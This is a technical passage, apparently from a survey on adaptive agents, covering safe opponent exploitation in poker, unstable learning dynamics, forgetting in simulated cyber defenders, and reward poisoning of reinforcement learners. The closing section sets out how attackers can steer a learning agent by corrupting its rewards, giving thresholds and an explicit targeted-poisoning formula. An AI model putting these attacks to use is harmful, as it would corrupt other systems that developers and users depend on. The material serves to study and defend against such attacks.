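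The balance must count expected payoffs, not actual winnings. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent may risk whatever it has won, and it plays at random in the first round. If it wins, it risks the point by playing paper in the second round, and an opponent who knows the rule plays scissors. A third of the time, the agent wins a point and loses it again. A third of the time, it draws and keeps playing at random. In the remaining third, it loses a point and has no winnings to risk on recovering it. On average, it ends up a third of a point behind, even though it never risked more than it had won.

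Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, an agent never departs from equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. They call an opponent's strategy a gift if another strategy would score higher against some equilibrium strategy. Rock, paper and scissors all average exactly 0 against uniformly random play, the game's only equilibrium strategy, so no opponent can give a gift and k stays at 0. The agent passes up 0.25 a round from the opponent who favours rock, because exploiting that opponent would risk losses that no earlier gifts have covered.

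In a version of the game with a fourth gesture that loses to all the others, the balance rises by 1 if the opponent makes that gesture while the agent is playing at random. That equals the exploitability of always playing paper, so the agent can play paper in the next round. If the opponent then plays rock, the balance rises to 2. If it plays scissors, the balance returns to 0 and the agent goes back to equilibrium.

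Poker players make many such mistakes, but an agent that waits for gifts can still miss many opportunities. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small fixed allowance for losses can be enough to exploit an opponent who offers no gifts. The agent mostly plays the equilibrium strategy and gives a tiny weight to a learning algorithm. Whenever equilibrium play has fallen far enough behind the best alternative, the agent doubles that weight and restarts the learning algorithm. Early mistakes lose little because the weight is small, and the gains that justify each increase cover the larger risk that follows.

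In rock-paper-scissors, this agent's expected total loss is at most 2 points, however long the match and whatever the opponent does. If the opponent keeps the same weakness, the agent's winnings eventually grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The full result requires an equilibrium strategy that uses every move. Otherwise, the agent can exploit the opponent only with the moves in its equilibrium strategy.

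The agent can take a long time to adapt, though. With the settings in the proof and a match of 10,000 rounds, the learning algorithm starts with a weight of about 1/445. Against the opponent who favours rock, the agent would play roughly 7,000 rounds before this weight first doubled. By then, an agent that always played paper would have won nearly 1,800 points. The guarantee is useful for very long matches, but in a short one the adapting agent would hardly differ from one that never adapted.

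### Hedging against a wrong model

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposed the restricted Nash response, a way for an agent willing to accept some risk from the start to get the most from it. The agent models its opponent, then solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability q and can otherwise play however it likes. At q = 0, the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and at q = 1, it is a best response to the model. In between, the agent exploits the suspected weakness while defending against an opponent who may not have it.

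*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) explains that this is equivalent to choosing the best reply to the model from all ε-safe strategies, for some value of ε. If the model is right, the agent therefore gets the most it can for the risk it takes.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the agent plays each move a third of the time if q is below two thirds. Between two thirds and eight ninths, it plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. It always plays paper only when q is above eight ninths. When the agent is fairly confident, it takes only the part of the gain that carries less risk, and it goes after the rest once it is almost certain.

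Poker shows a similar pattern. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, calculated restricted responses to several opponents in Leduc poker. Against one who called far too often, a response with q = 0.5 captured 46% of a full best response's winnings but was only 6% as exploitable.

They also found that the most exploitable of the strategies they compared, at 3.01 chips a hand, was the best response to the mildest opponent, which played nearly perfectly. Many choices are almost equally good against such an opponent, but a best response always picks whichever is slightly better. This makes the strategy extreme, so it risks large losses to other opponents even though it gains little against this one.

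An agent still has to choose q, and no single value suits every opponent. A value that is safe under one model of the opponent can be dangerous under another. The model will also be wrong in places, particularly early in a match.

### Calculating the worst case before playing

Li and Huang deal with both problems by having the agent check each finished strategy against a perfect opponent before playing it. The agent repeats the following process during a match:

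1. It starts with a near-equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions, sorting them into 12 kinds of situation, such as facing a raise with a pair.
2. At six checkpoints in an 800-hand match, it compares the opponent's frequencies with those of an equilibrium player. It accepts a difference only when the whole confidence interval lies more than ten percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency.
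3. It builds a cautious model of the opponent, which consists of equilibrium play plus the smallest deviations that fit the evidence.
4. It calculates a restricted response to this model, using one of seven values of q between 0 and 0.9.
5. It calculates how much more a perfect opponent would win against this response than against equilibrium play. Li and Huang call the result the strategy's certificate.
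6. If the certificate is within a set budget, the agent can play that exact strategy until the next checkpoint. If not, it tries a lower q. When there is budget to spare, it tests up to two higher values.

The certificate doesn't depend on the model of the opponent. A wrong model can make the agent miss a weakness or respond to one that isn't there, but it cannot push the expected loss above the budget, even if the opponent adapts and can see the agent's strategy. The near-equilibrium strategy used for comparison isn't perfect, so its error adds slightly to the bound.

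In the main test, the agent had a budget of 0.15 chips a hand and played 24 opponents. Half made one or two obvious blunders, and the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium throughout the game. The table shows the average gain per hand in the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain over equilibrium play | Exploitability of the riskiest strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with full knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
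| Yes-or-no gate | 0.034 | Not certified |
| Choosing at random between best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with q fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The gate tests a suspected weakness in one hand out of ten and switches to a full best response only after its winnings confirm the weakness. Li and Huang's agent gained 6.2 times as much as the gate. The ratio is this large partly because the gate lost to three opponents, as it never finished testing some suspected weaknesses and kept taking losses on the tests.

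The random-choice method used the same model of the opponent as Li and Huang's agent and chose between a full best response and equilibrium play with equal probability. It earned slightly more than their agent but was almost 14 times as exploitable. The crude mixture in rock-paper-scissors had a milder version of the same fault.

The restricted response with a fixed q did almost as well as Li and Huang's method and stayed within the budget, but it could not guarantee this. In a smaller comparison, raising its q to 0.7 increased its exploitability to 0.248. So the main benefit of the certificate is that it gives the agent's worst case beforehand, and the gain over a well-chosen fixed q is small.

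Li and Huang also tested the agent against opponents designed to exploit its learning. One showed a large weakness, waited for the agent to respond to it, and then played perfectly against the agent's new strategy. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 without the budget. The researchers audited 36,000 hands across three such opponents and three games, and the expected loss in every hand stayed within the certificate, allowing 0.005 chips for numerical error. Since the certificate covers every possible opponent, the audit mainly checks that the program works as intended.

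The guarantee limits the loss in each hand, not over the whole match. At 0.15 chips a hand, an agent could in theory lose 120 chips over 800 hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule instead keeps the expected total from falling below what equilibrium play guarantees. However, the looser limit lets Li and Huang's agent start exploiting an opponent without waiting for gifts.

The agent has to wait for evidence, which can take a long time. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time when an equilibrium player would take it 10% of the time, the agent needs about 1,000 observations to be sure of the difference. But an 800-hand match provides only 40 to 155 observations for each kind of situation.

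The problem was worse in a larger version of Leduc with five card ranks instead of three. Of 12 opponents with small deviations throughout their play, the agent had confirmed a weakness in none after 800 hands, one after 2,400 and four after 5,000. By then, its average gain was 0.007 chips a hand, while a best response with full knowledge would have gained 0.38. Three other opponents made obvious blunders worth at least 1.3 chips a hand, but in a situation so rare that the agent gained nothing from them in 800 hands.

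### Estimating the risk instead

Another approach is to train a model to predict the risk of each departure from safe play. In *SafeAdapt-Poker*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) start with a frozen near-equilibrium policy, the anchor, and give the agent a fixed budget for departing from it over a whole session. Each departure uses up part of the budget, which the agent cannot refill. They measure departures by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. Changing a 50–50 choice to 60–40 uses about 0.02.

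Before each decision, the agent considers departures of several sizes. One trained model predicts the chance that a departure would lose more than a set amount if the agent immediately returned to the anchor. Another estimates how much future gain the agent would give up by using part of the budget now. The agent rules out departures that seem too risky, then picks the one with the highest expected gain minus the value of the budget it would use. If the opponent's recent actions differ too much from its earlier ones, the agent returns to the anchor.

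In Leduc, this agent gained 0.0718 against weak opponents, relative to the anchor, and lost 0.0126 against the opponent that harmed it most. An ordinary best response gained 0.1102 but lost 0.1846, and a restricted Nash response gained 0.0412 and lost 0.0417. These figures are not comparable with Li and Huang's because the opponents were different. When an opponent faked a weakness and then changed its play, the agent recovered in 11.9 hands on average, compared with 41.7 for an agent that relied on counts of past actions.

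Saving the budget also helped. In a test where the best opportunities came late, the agent had enough budget left for 78% of them, compared with 63% for a version that ignored the future.

Adaptation still made the agent more exploitable. The anchor's exploitability was 0.0163, and the adapting agent's was 0.0264, the lowest of any adaptive method in the comparison.

The KL budget provides only a weak mathematical guarantee. If B is the total budget and U is the most an agent can win or lose, the agent's expected return can differ from the anchor's by at most U√(2B). In the version of Leduc that Li and Huang use, a player can lose up to 13 chips in a hand. A budget of 0.02 is enough for a single change from 50–50 to 60–40 in the entire session, but it would allow an average loss of 13 × 0.2 = 2.6 chips a hand. To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.15 chips a hand, the budget would have to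 be less than 0.00007.

So most of the agent's protection comes from the trained risk model and the tests used to select its controller. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration can get worse for opponents unlike those it covered, and an adversary has an incentive to behave differently from those opponents. Li and Huang's certificate avoids this weakness because it covers all opponents, including unseen ones.

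### Why exact certificates need small games

To calculate a certificate, a program must find the perfect reply to the agent's strategy. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, explain that this conventionally means going through the entire game tree, which contains every possible sequence of cards and actions. Li and Huang's program did this in about 3 milliseconds for Leduc. Calculating the restricted response took 6.6 seconds for Leduc and 35 seconds for the version with five ranks. Full-size no-limit poker has far too many decision points for either calculation.

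Checking only the situations that have come up so far isn't enough, because a change in strategy may create a weakness in a part of the game that the opponent hasn't yet tried. Hidden cards make the problem harder. A perfect opponent can't see the agent's hand, so its best move depends on how the agent would play each hand it might hold.

Developers of poker programs usually solve a simplified game that treats similar hands and bet sizes as the same, then translate the solution back to the full game. A certificate for the simplified game wouldn't cover bets that the simplification leaves out. The translated strategy is also exploitable, so an agent that plays it isn't guaranteed the full value of the game even if it never adapts.

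Jeary and Turrini therefore suggest a weaker guarantee, that adapting will not leave the agent worse off than the worst case of its starting strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that the traditional standard is too strict when ordinary strategies are already exploitable. The weaker guarantee is more realistic, but Jeary and Turrini's method still has to calculate the starting strategy's worst case, and they tested it only on simplified forms of poker.

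In larger games, researchers can train an attacker against the agent, as Shen and How did, but this gives only a lower bound on the agent's worst-case loss. Certifying that loss requires an upper bound. Li and Huang leave reliable upper bounds for full-size poker to future work.

Even those would require a complete list of what the opponent can do. Poker's rules provide one, but nobody can write such a list for the web pages a browsing agent might encounter. Developers of such agents have to judge each update by how well the agent performs against the attacks they can find.

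## Why can learning become unstable when nobody tampers with it?

An update can make an agent worse even when its rewards are accurate and nobody is trying to mislead it. Two players that learn by playing against each other can circle an equilibrium without reaching it. A policy trained on recorded data often gets worse when it starts to learn online. Over longer periods, a neural network can lose old skills or the ability to learn new ones. Each problem has remedies, but several hold the agent close to its old behaviour, which also slows its response to a new attack.

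### Two learners chasing each other

The simplest example is a game in which one player picks a number x, the other picks a number y, and the first pays the second xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Suppose both players adjust their numbers a little at a time, at the same moment, each in the direction that helps them most. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are:

x ← x − 0.1y and y ← y + 0.1x

Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, one step takes the players to x = 1 and y = 0.1. Their squared distance from the equilibrium grows from 1 to 1.01, and it grows by 1% at every later step. After 100 steps, the players are about 64% further away than when they started.

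Each step is at right angles to the line between the players' position and the equilibrium, so it always ends slightly further from the equilibrium, like a step along the tangent of a circle. Smaller steps reduce the drift. A thousand steps of 0.01 take the players about as far around the equilibrium as a hundred steps of 0.1, and leave them only 5% further out than they started. But no step size brings them closer. In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) also analyse what happens when the players take turns, so that each responds to the other's latest number. The distance then stays within fixed limits, but it still doesn't shrink to zero.

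Games in which players choose their moves with probabilities behave similarly. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of learning rules in which each player favours the moves that have earned the most so far, with a penalty that prevents it from relying entirely on the best one. The paper assumes that players adjust continuously. For two-player zero-sum games in which some equilibrium uses every move, as in rock-paper-scissors, it proves that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players use different penalties. When no equilibrium uses every move, the players gradually drop the moves that no equilibrium uses and keep shifting among the rest. They can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

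Real programs learn in separate steps, which adds the outward drift seen in the xy game. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that players using a standard rule from this family drift away from an equilibrium that uses every move, towards strategies that almost never use some moves. Shrinking the steps over time doesn't prevent this.

### Why the average can settle when the players do not

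These results are consistent with the well-known theorem that learners with low regret converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games, because the theorem is about their average strategies. To prove it, suppose that player A earns an average of u per round and player B earns −u. If A's regret is at most a per round, no single strategy would have earned A more than u + a against B's average strategy. If B's regret is at most b per round, no single strategy of B's would have held A's average strategy below u − b. The two average strategies are therefore exploitable by at most a + b in total, which shrinks to zero as the regrets do.

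The proof puts no limit on how exploitable a player is at any one time. Someone who plays rock for 100 rounds, then paper for 100 and scissors for 100 has a balanced average, but an opponent who notices the pattern can win nearly every round. Averaging can also fail in games that don't limit the players' positions. In the xy game, the players' average position also spirals outwards when both move at the same time.

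To play its average strategy, an agent would have to store its past policies, draw one at random before each game and follow it to the end. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) points out that neural networks are difficult to average over time. Developers normally deploy the latest policy or a chosen checkpoint, which may come from any point on the cycle. More training can then make the agent more exploitable, even though the learning rule is working as its theory predicts.

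### Making the latest policy converge

One remedy is for each player to work out where a normal step would take both of them, then take its real step in the direction that would be best from there. In the xy game with a step size of 0.1, this multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 0.9901 each time, so after 100 steps the players are about 39% closer. Optimistic updates get a similar effect with less computation. They use twice the latest payoffs minus the previous ones, which assumes that the most recent change will continue.

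How well this works depends on the game. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) studies the optimistic version of Bailey and Piliouras's rule. If the game has exactly one equilibrium and it uses every move, the distance to it eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step. But the time this takes can grow exponentially with 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. Learning can therefore take extremely long to settle if the equilibrium rarely uses some move.

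*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) traces the delay to the rule's memory of past payoffs. In the paper's example, one player builds up a long record in favour of its first move. The opponent then shifts its strategy until the second move is just as good, but the player barely reacts because the record still favours the first. The opponent keeps shifting and overshoots the equilibrium. An optimistic rule based on ordinary gradient steps gives old payoffs less influence, and its worst-case error over T rounds falls in proportion to 1/√T, regardless of δ.

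These theorems assume that both players use the same kind of learning rule and see what every move would have earned. A deployed agent can't choose how its adversary learns, and it usually sees only the result of the move it made. The evidence for using optimistic updates to reduce instability is therefore stronger for self-play before deployment than for learning afterwards.

Regularisation is the other main remedy. Perolat and colleagues subtract a penalty from a player's reward when that player departs from a reference policy, or anchor, and add the same amount to the opponent's reward to keep the game zero-sum. Play then converges, but to the equilibrium of the altered game. In one form of matching pennies, for example, the equilibrium strategy is to play the first side of the coin 11 times in 13. With an anchor that plays both sides equally, play converges to a different strategy. To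 recover the original equilibrium, they let play settle, make the result the new anchor, and repeat.

If the anchor never moves, some error remains. *NashDreamer* (2026) contrasts Perolat and colleagues' method, which provably reaches an equilibrium, with magnetic mirror descent, a simpler method with a fixed anchor. Magnetic mirror descent is guaranteed to reach only a state in which players play better moves more often but still sometimes play worse ones, so they stay somewhat exploitable.

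The stronger guarantee has not led to better results with neural networks. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared seven algorithms in 7,000 training runs on five games, each with millions of decision situations but small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. When encouraged to randomise more than is usual in single-agent tasks, general-purpose methods such as PPO did at least as well as the specialised game-theoretic ones, including a later version of Perolat and colleagues' method. The evidence is limited because four of the five games were similar and the researchers tested only the original form of the double oracle method for neural networks, not extended versions like the one BAE Systems used.

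Encouraging an agent to randomise amounts to using an anchor that plays every move equally often, which is wasteful when most moves are bad. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) replaces this uniform anchor with a moving average of the agent's own weights. In one test, a version of rock-paper-scissors, players had to walk to a square on a grid to make each move and forfeited if they didn't arrive in time. The uniform anchor pulled the agent towards wandering and forfeiting. Even when that anchor's strength fell steadily during training, the agent made no progress for about 7 million steps, whereas with the moving anchor it converged within 2 million. The averaged network was usually less exploitable than the latest one, so averaging weights can provide some of the benefit of averaging strategies. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the moving anchor had no clear advantage.

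### The drop when training moves online

Developers often train a policy on recorded data first, because this is cheaper and safer than letting an untrained policy act. The policy may then get worse as soon as it starts learning from its own experience, even if the task is the same.

The cause is usually the critic, a network that estimates the return the agent can expect after each action. To learn the value of one action, the critic uses its estimate for the best action that could follow. Suppose three possible next actions are each worth 10, and the critic estimates them at 7, 10 and 13. Using the highest estimate makes the earlier action look 3 points too valuable, and the error spreads to the actions before it. An agent that learns online would try the overrated action and discover its true value, but recorded data can't correct the error if nobody in the recordings took that action.

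Once online, the agent reaches situations that the recordings rarely or never covered. Researchers call this distribution shift. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) explains that the critic's estimates are poorly calibrated in these situations, which makes the online updates unstable.

An established defence is to lower the estimates of actions that have little support in the data, but this can make the estimates too low. Suppose the critic values a good action at 4 when it is worth 10. The agent tries a mediocre action online, correctly learns that it is worth 6, and abandons the good one. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how Cal-QL (Nakamoto et al., 2023) addresses this by preventing the lowered estimates from falling below the value of a reference policy. If the reference policy earns 8, the good action's estimate can't fall below 8,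 and an action worth 6 no longer looks better.

The drop was still an active research problem in 2025 and 2026. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces failures to value estimates that grow without limit and to rapidly rising errors on the original data. It sorts cases by how the pretrained policy compares with the recorded behaviour, since that affects what is worth preserving. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second critic trained specifically to handle online experience, which improved performance in almost all test environments after 300,000 online steps. The critic also reduced the error in value estimates early on, though the researchers measured this in three environments where they already knew the method worked well.

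Another approach is to let the policy act for a while before changing it. In robotics, *FORCE* (2026) collects a small batch of the pretrained policy's own experience, adds it to the recordings and recalibrates the critic on the mixture. The critic's training data then includes some of the situations this policy gets into.

*Robo-ValueRL* notes that many earlier studies used small benchmarks, and that work on larger robot systems mainly reports final performance. The final score leaves out the temporary drop in performance during learning, when a deployed agent's users and adversaries are already interacting with a weakened policy.

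### Forgetting an old attacker

An agent that gets through this transition can still lose skills it isn't using. Sylvester and de Lemos (2025), in *Knowledge Retention for Generic Reinforcement Learning Policies in Autonomous Cyber Defence*, measured this loss in CAGE Challenge 2, the simulated company network that BAE's defenders also faced. Its scripted attackers include Meander, which explores the network and takes over one section at a time, and BLine, which has the layout in advance and goes straight to the main server.

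The researchers trained a defender against one attacker for 600,000 steps, then against the other for 400,000. They tested it against both and averaged the results over ten training runs. They also tried a remedy that requires no further practice against the first attacker. It adds a penalty to PPO when the defender's choices differ from those of a frozen copy made before the second stage. The defender's scores in the table are negative, and the best possible score is near zero. Arrows show the change during the second stage.

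| Training order | Simulated ordinary users | First attacker, standard PPO | First attacker, with penalty | Second attacker, standard PPO | Second attacker, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meander, BLine | No | −25.92 → −46.28 | −27.94 → −23.31 | −18.16 | −21.45 |
| BLine, Meander | No | −18.04 → −37.11 | −12.57 → −21.73 | −20.84 | −27.07 |
| Meander, BLine | Yes | −26.67 → −31.03 | −25.01 → −25.70 | −19.20 | −23.79 |
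| BLine, Meander | Yes | −24.89 → −70.01 | −24.56 → −31.23 | −29.99 | −28.15 |

Defenders trained with standard PPO forgot in all four cases. In the worst case, the defender's losses to BLine nearly tripled. It ended up doing worse against BLine than a defender trained only against Meander, which scored −50.03 in the same setting.

The penalty greatly reduced the forgetting. Sylvester and de Lemos report that it improved the combined score against both attackers by 22.11% on average, with improvements ranging from 1.5% to 40.6% across the four cases. In three of those cases, however, the defender did worse against the new attacker than it did with standard PPO.

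When the researchers added a third attacker that combined the two styles, the defenders kept their earlier skills. But when training began with this hybrid attacker, then moved to BLine and finally Meander, losses against BLine rose from 20.94 to 37.39. A stronger penalty helped in that case, but in other cases a strong penalty stopped the defender from learning about the new attacker. The right strength varies with the attackers and their order, and finding it requires testing against both old and new attackers.

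Another limit of the method is that it compares the defender with its frozen copy only in situations that arise against the new attacker. If the old attacker creates situations that the new one never does, the penalty doesn't directly constrain how the defender behaves in them.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can lose plasticity, which is its ability to learn new things. This is different from forgetting what it already knows, and either can happen without the other. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from about 89% early on to about 77% by the 2,000th task, roughly what a simple linear model achieves. The later tasks were no harder, so the decline came from the network's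 long training. The researchers kept networks adaptable by continually resetting a small number of their least useful units to random values.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested the same ability without a fixed list of tasks. They rewarded an agent for behaving in ways that it could predict if it kept learning but would predict badly if it stopped. To keep earning this reward, the agent had to keep changing how it behaved and keep learning about the changes. Ordinary deep networks had difficulty sustaining this. Deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps between layers, did better, and improved as they grew. They aren't a practical substitute, because they can represent only linear relationships, however many layers they have. The test was artificial and involved no opponent.

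Behdin and colleagues see forgetting and loss of plasticity as faults of current learning methods, not as reasons to stop learning after deployment. They suspect that tools designed for fixed tasks are part of the problem. They cite a 2024 study by Degris and colleagues in which two of the most common optimisers, RMSProp and Adam, were unsuitable for adjusting step sizes in a simple continual learning problem.

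Loss of plasticity is easy to miss while conditions stay the same, because the agent can keep using what it already knows. It shows when a new attack arrives and the updates no longer help. By then, the agent is almost as fixed a target as a frozen one, though its developers may be counting on it to adapt.

### Which remedies conflict

The most direct conflict is between keeping old behaviour and learning a new defence. Magnetic mirror descent shows how strongly an anchor can resist change. If one ignores its separate limit on the size of each update, the agent maximises its expected payoff minus α times the KL divergence from the anchor. The best policy then follows a simple rule:

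probability of an action ∝ its probability under the anchor × e^(value of the action / α)

Suppose the agent must choose between an old response and a new one. If the anchor uses the new response 20% of the time, the new response's value must exceed the old one's by 1.4α before the agent will use it half the time. The required advantage rises to 4.6α if the anchor uses the new response 1% of the time, and to 6.9α at 0.1%. A new kind of attack may well require a response that the old policy almost never used, and the anchor restricts the agent most in that case.

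A moving anchor eventually lets the agent's weights move far from where they started, but it then stops protecting old skills. If Maidment and colleagues' anchor moved 1% of the way towards the agent's current weights after each update, the original weights would make up half of it after 69 updates. A faster anchor would let the agent respond to a new attack sooner, but also abandon an old defence sooner.

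Training on recorded data involves the same compromise. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the caution that keeps offline learning stable can later prevent an agent from exploring as much as it needs to, which slows its improvement online. *FORCE* warns that holding a policy strictly to its old behaviour stops it from correcting its mistakes.

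Remedies for loss of plasticity may work against remedies for forgetting. Resetting a unit that contributes little against today's opponents might erase part of the defence against one that hasn't appeared for months. Cai and colleagues' result implies a similar trade-off, since a rule that quickly discounts old payoffs converges faster but keeps less evidence about an opponent who may return. An adaptive adversary can exploit slow learning by switching to a new attack, or fast forgetting by alternating between old ones.

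Some methods preserve old skills without keeping the whole policy fixed. An agent can keep practising against old adversaries, as Tseng and colleagues' Go agent did. It can also keep separate policies, as Liu and colleagues' agent does, so that learning to favour one doesn't overwrite another. Sylvester and de Lemos avoided relying on old training environments because running and maintaining them takes more resources as the number of attackers grows. An agent with separate policies can switch quickly to a defence it already has, but a new attack may require one it lacks.

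## How can an attacker steer an agent through what it learns from?

Learning can go wrong even when every reward is accurate, but an attacker who can change the rewards or other data an agent learns from can choose how it goes wrong. How much the attacker has to change depends mainly on how close the agent's options are in value and how much unaltered data contradicts the false data.

### Making the worse action look better

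Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions and tracks the average reward from each. The good action gives a reward of 0.6 and the bad one 0.4. An attacker who can change every reward by up to Δ can best mislead the agent by subtracting Δ from the good action's reward and adding Δ to the bad one's, which shrinks the gap from 0.2 to 0.2 − 2Δ. The agent starts to prefer the bad action once Δ is more than 0.1, half the original gap.

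If the attacker can change only a fraction f of the rewards, each by Δ, then each average moves by fΔ, and the attack works only if fΔ is more than 0.1. An attacker who can change a reward by 0.5 must reach over 20% of the rewards, and one who can change a reward by 0.2 must reach over half.

An attacker can sometimes change rewards less in total by lowering only the good action's reward and leaving the bad action's alone. Each change then has to be larger than 0.2, but the attacker makes one only when the agent tries the good action, which a successful attack makes rare. If the agent picks at random between the two actions in 10% of steps and otherwise takes the one with the higher average reward, it will try the good action in only 5% of steps once it prefers the bad one.

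The effect also outlasts the attack. Suppose the agent tried the good action 100 times, and the attacker lowered the reward to 0.3 each time. After the attacker leaves, the agent needs more than 50 trials with unaltered rewards to bring its average for that action back above 0.4. This takes about 1,000 steps if the agent tries the good action in 5% of them, and an agent that never explores would not recover.

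### How large each change must be

In longer tasks, an action also affects later rewards. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that uses Q-learning. The agent keeps a table that estimates the discounted return after each action in each state, and it usually takes the action with the highest estimate. At every step, the attacker sees the whole table, the agent's state and action, and the true reward, then adds a number between −Δ and Δ to the reward. The attacker in effect controls a system whose state includes the agent's table, and aims to minimise the number of steps in which the actions with the highest estimates differ from a target policy.

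Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Changing every reward by at most Δ can shift an estimate by at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ). Two estimates can therefore move towards each other by at most twice that amount, and if this is less than the gap between them, their order stays the same. Zhang and colleagues derive a lower threshold from this argument, and an upper one by constructing an attack that works:

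the attack fails if Δ < (1 − γ)/2 × gap

the attack succeeds if Δ > (1 + γ)/2 × gap

The gap is the largest difference in value between the best action and the attacker's choice, across all states where the attacker wants a particular action. An attack fails here if the attacker can't keep the target policy in place, although the agent may not settle on the right policy either. If Δ is below (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best actions in any state, the agent eventually learns the right policy everywhere.

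With γ = 0, as in the two-action example, both thresholds are half the gap. With γ = 0.9, they are 5% and 95% of it. In the paper's main example, an agent moves along a row of five positions. It loses 0.1 per move and earns 1 at the right-hand end, while the attacker wants it to walk into the wall at the left-hand end. The thresholds in this example are 0.0069 and 0.132. The theory doesn't determine what happens between them, but attacks limited to changes of 0.1, the penalty for a single move, worked in tests.

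Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good actions are worth much more than bad ones. This helps only if the attacker can't make larger changes as the rewards grow. Under Cursor Tab's simplified reward, a false rejection changes the reward from 0.75 to −0.25, however good the suggestion was. Where rewards come from users' clicks, developers therefore need to limit the share of responses that attackers control.

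### Why it helps to watch the agent learn

A non-adaptive attack sets the altered reward for each state and action in advance. It takes effect once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough, but with random exploration the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states.

An adaptive attacker reads the agent's table of value estimates and uses it to steer the agent toward chosen states. The attack by Zhang and colleagues starts with the target state farthest from the agent's starting point. It adjusts rewards to draw the agent there, then keeps adjusting them until the target action has the highest estimate in that state. It then moves on to the next target state without undoing what the agent learned in the first. In grid-like environments with few target states, the time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states.

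In the five-position example, under a non-adaptive attack with changes of up to 0.2, the target policy was not in place for an average of 9,430 of 100,000 steps. That average fell to 30.4 steps under an adaptive attack with changes of up to 1, and to 13 under a version that the researchers improved with reinforcement learning. The adaptive attacks' looser limit explains some of the difference. But when every attack could make changes of up to 2, the non-adaptive attack's time still grew roughly exponentially with the length of the row, while the adaptive attack's time grew in proportion to the length. With a limit of 0.1, adapting gave no advantage. Developers could therefore remove much of this advantage by restricting the size of rewards, and some of it by keeping the agent's estimates private.

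### Attacking an unknown learner

Attackers may be able to steer an agent without reading its internal estimates, which few of them can do. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack that starts with no knowledge of the learning algorithm or the environment, yet is nearly as efficient as the best fully informed attack. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) made neural-network agents learn poor policies by corrupting rewards in a small fraction of training steps.

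Xu and Singh (2025), in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, steer such agents towards a policy of the attacker's choice. Their attack replaces each reward as follows:

altered reward = true reward − Δ × distance between the agent's action and the target action

The distance runs from 0 to 1. When the agent chooses from a list of separate actions, the distance is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. As in the attack on the two-action agent that needed less tampering, the attacker doesn't tamper when the agent does what the attacker wants. Xu and Singh call this the "adaptive target attack", but it is non-adaptive in Zhang and colleagues' sense because it ignores what the agent has learned so far. The attack relies on the agent being good at finding the actions that seem to give the most reward, so a more efficient learner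 is easier to steer.

The table shows some results from a 2023 version of the paper, in which Xu and Singh tested several simulated control tasks. "Random" targets are arbitrary policies, and "expert" targets are policies that perform well in the original task.

| Task and target | Largest change per step | Average distance from target, no attack | Average distance from target, under attack | Average change per step |
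|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, random | 5 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Acrobot, expert | 5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CartPole, expert | 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, random | 20 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Hopper, expert | 20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d, expert | 30 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

In Acrobot, which has discrete actions, the agent departed from the random target policy in only 2% of steps. The attack was much less effective in Walker2d, even with larger changes.

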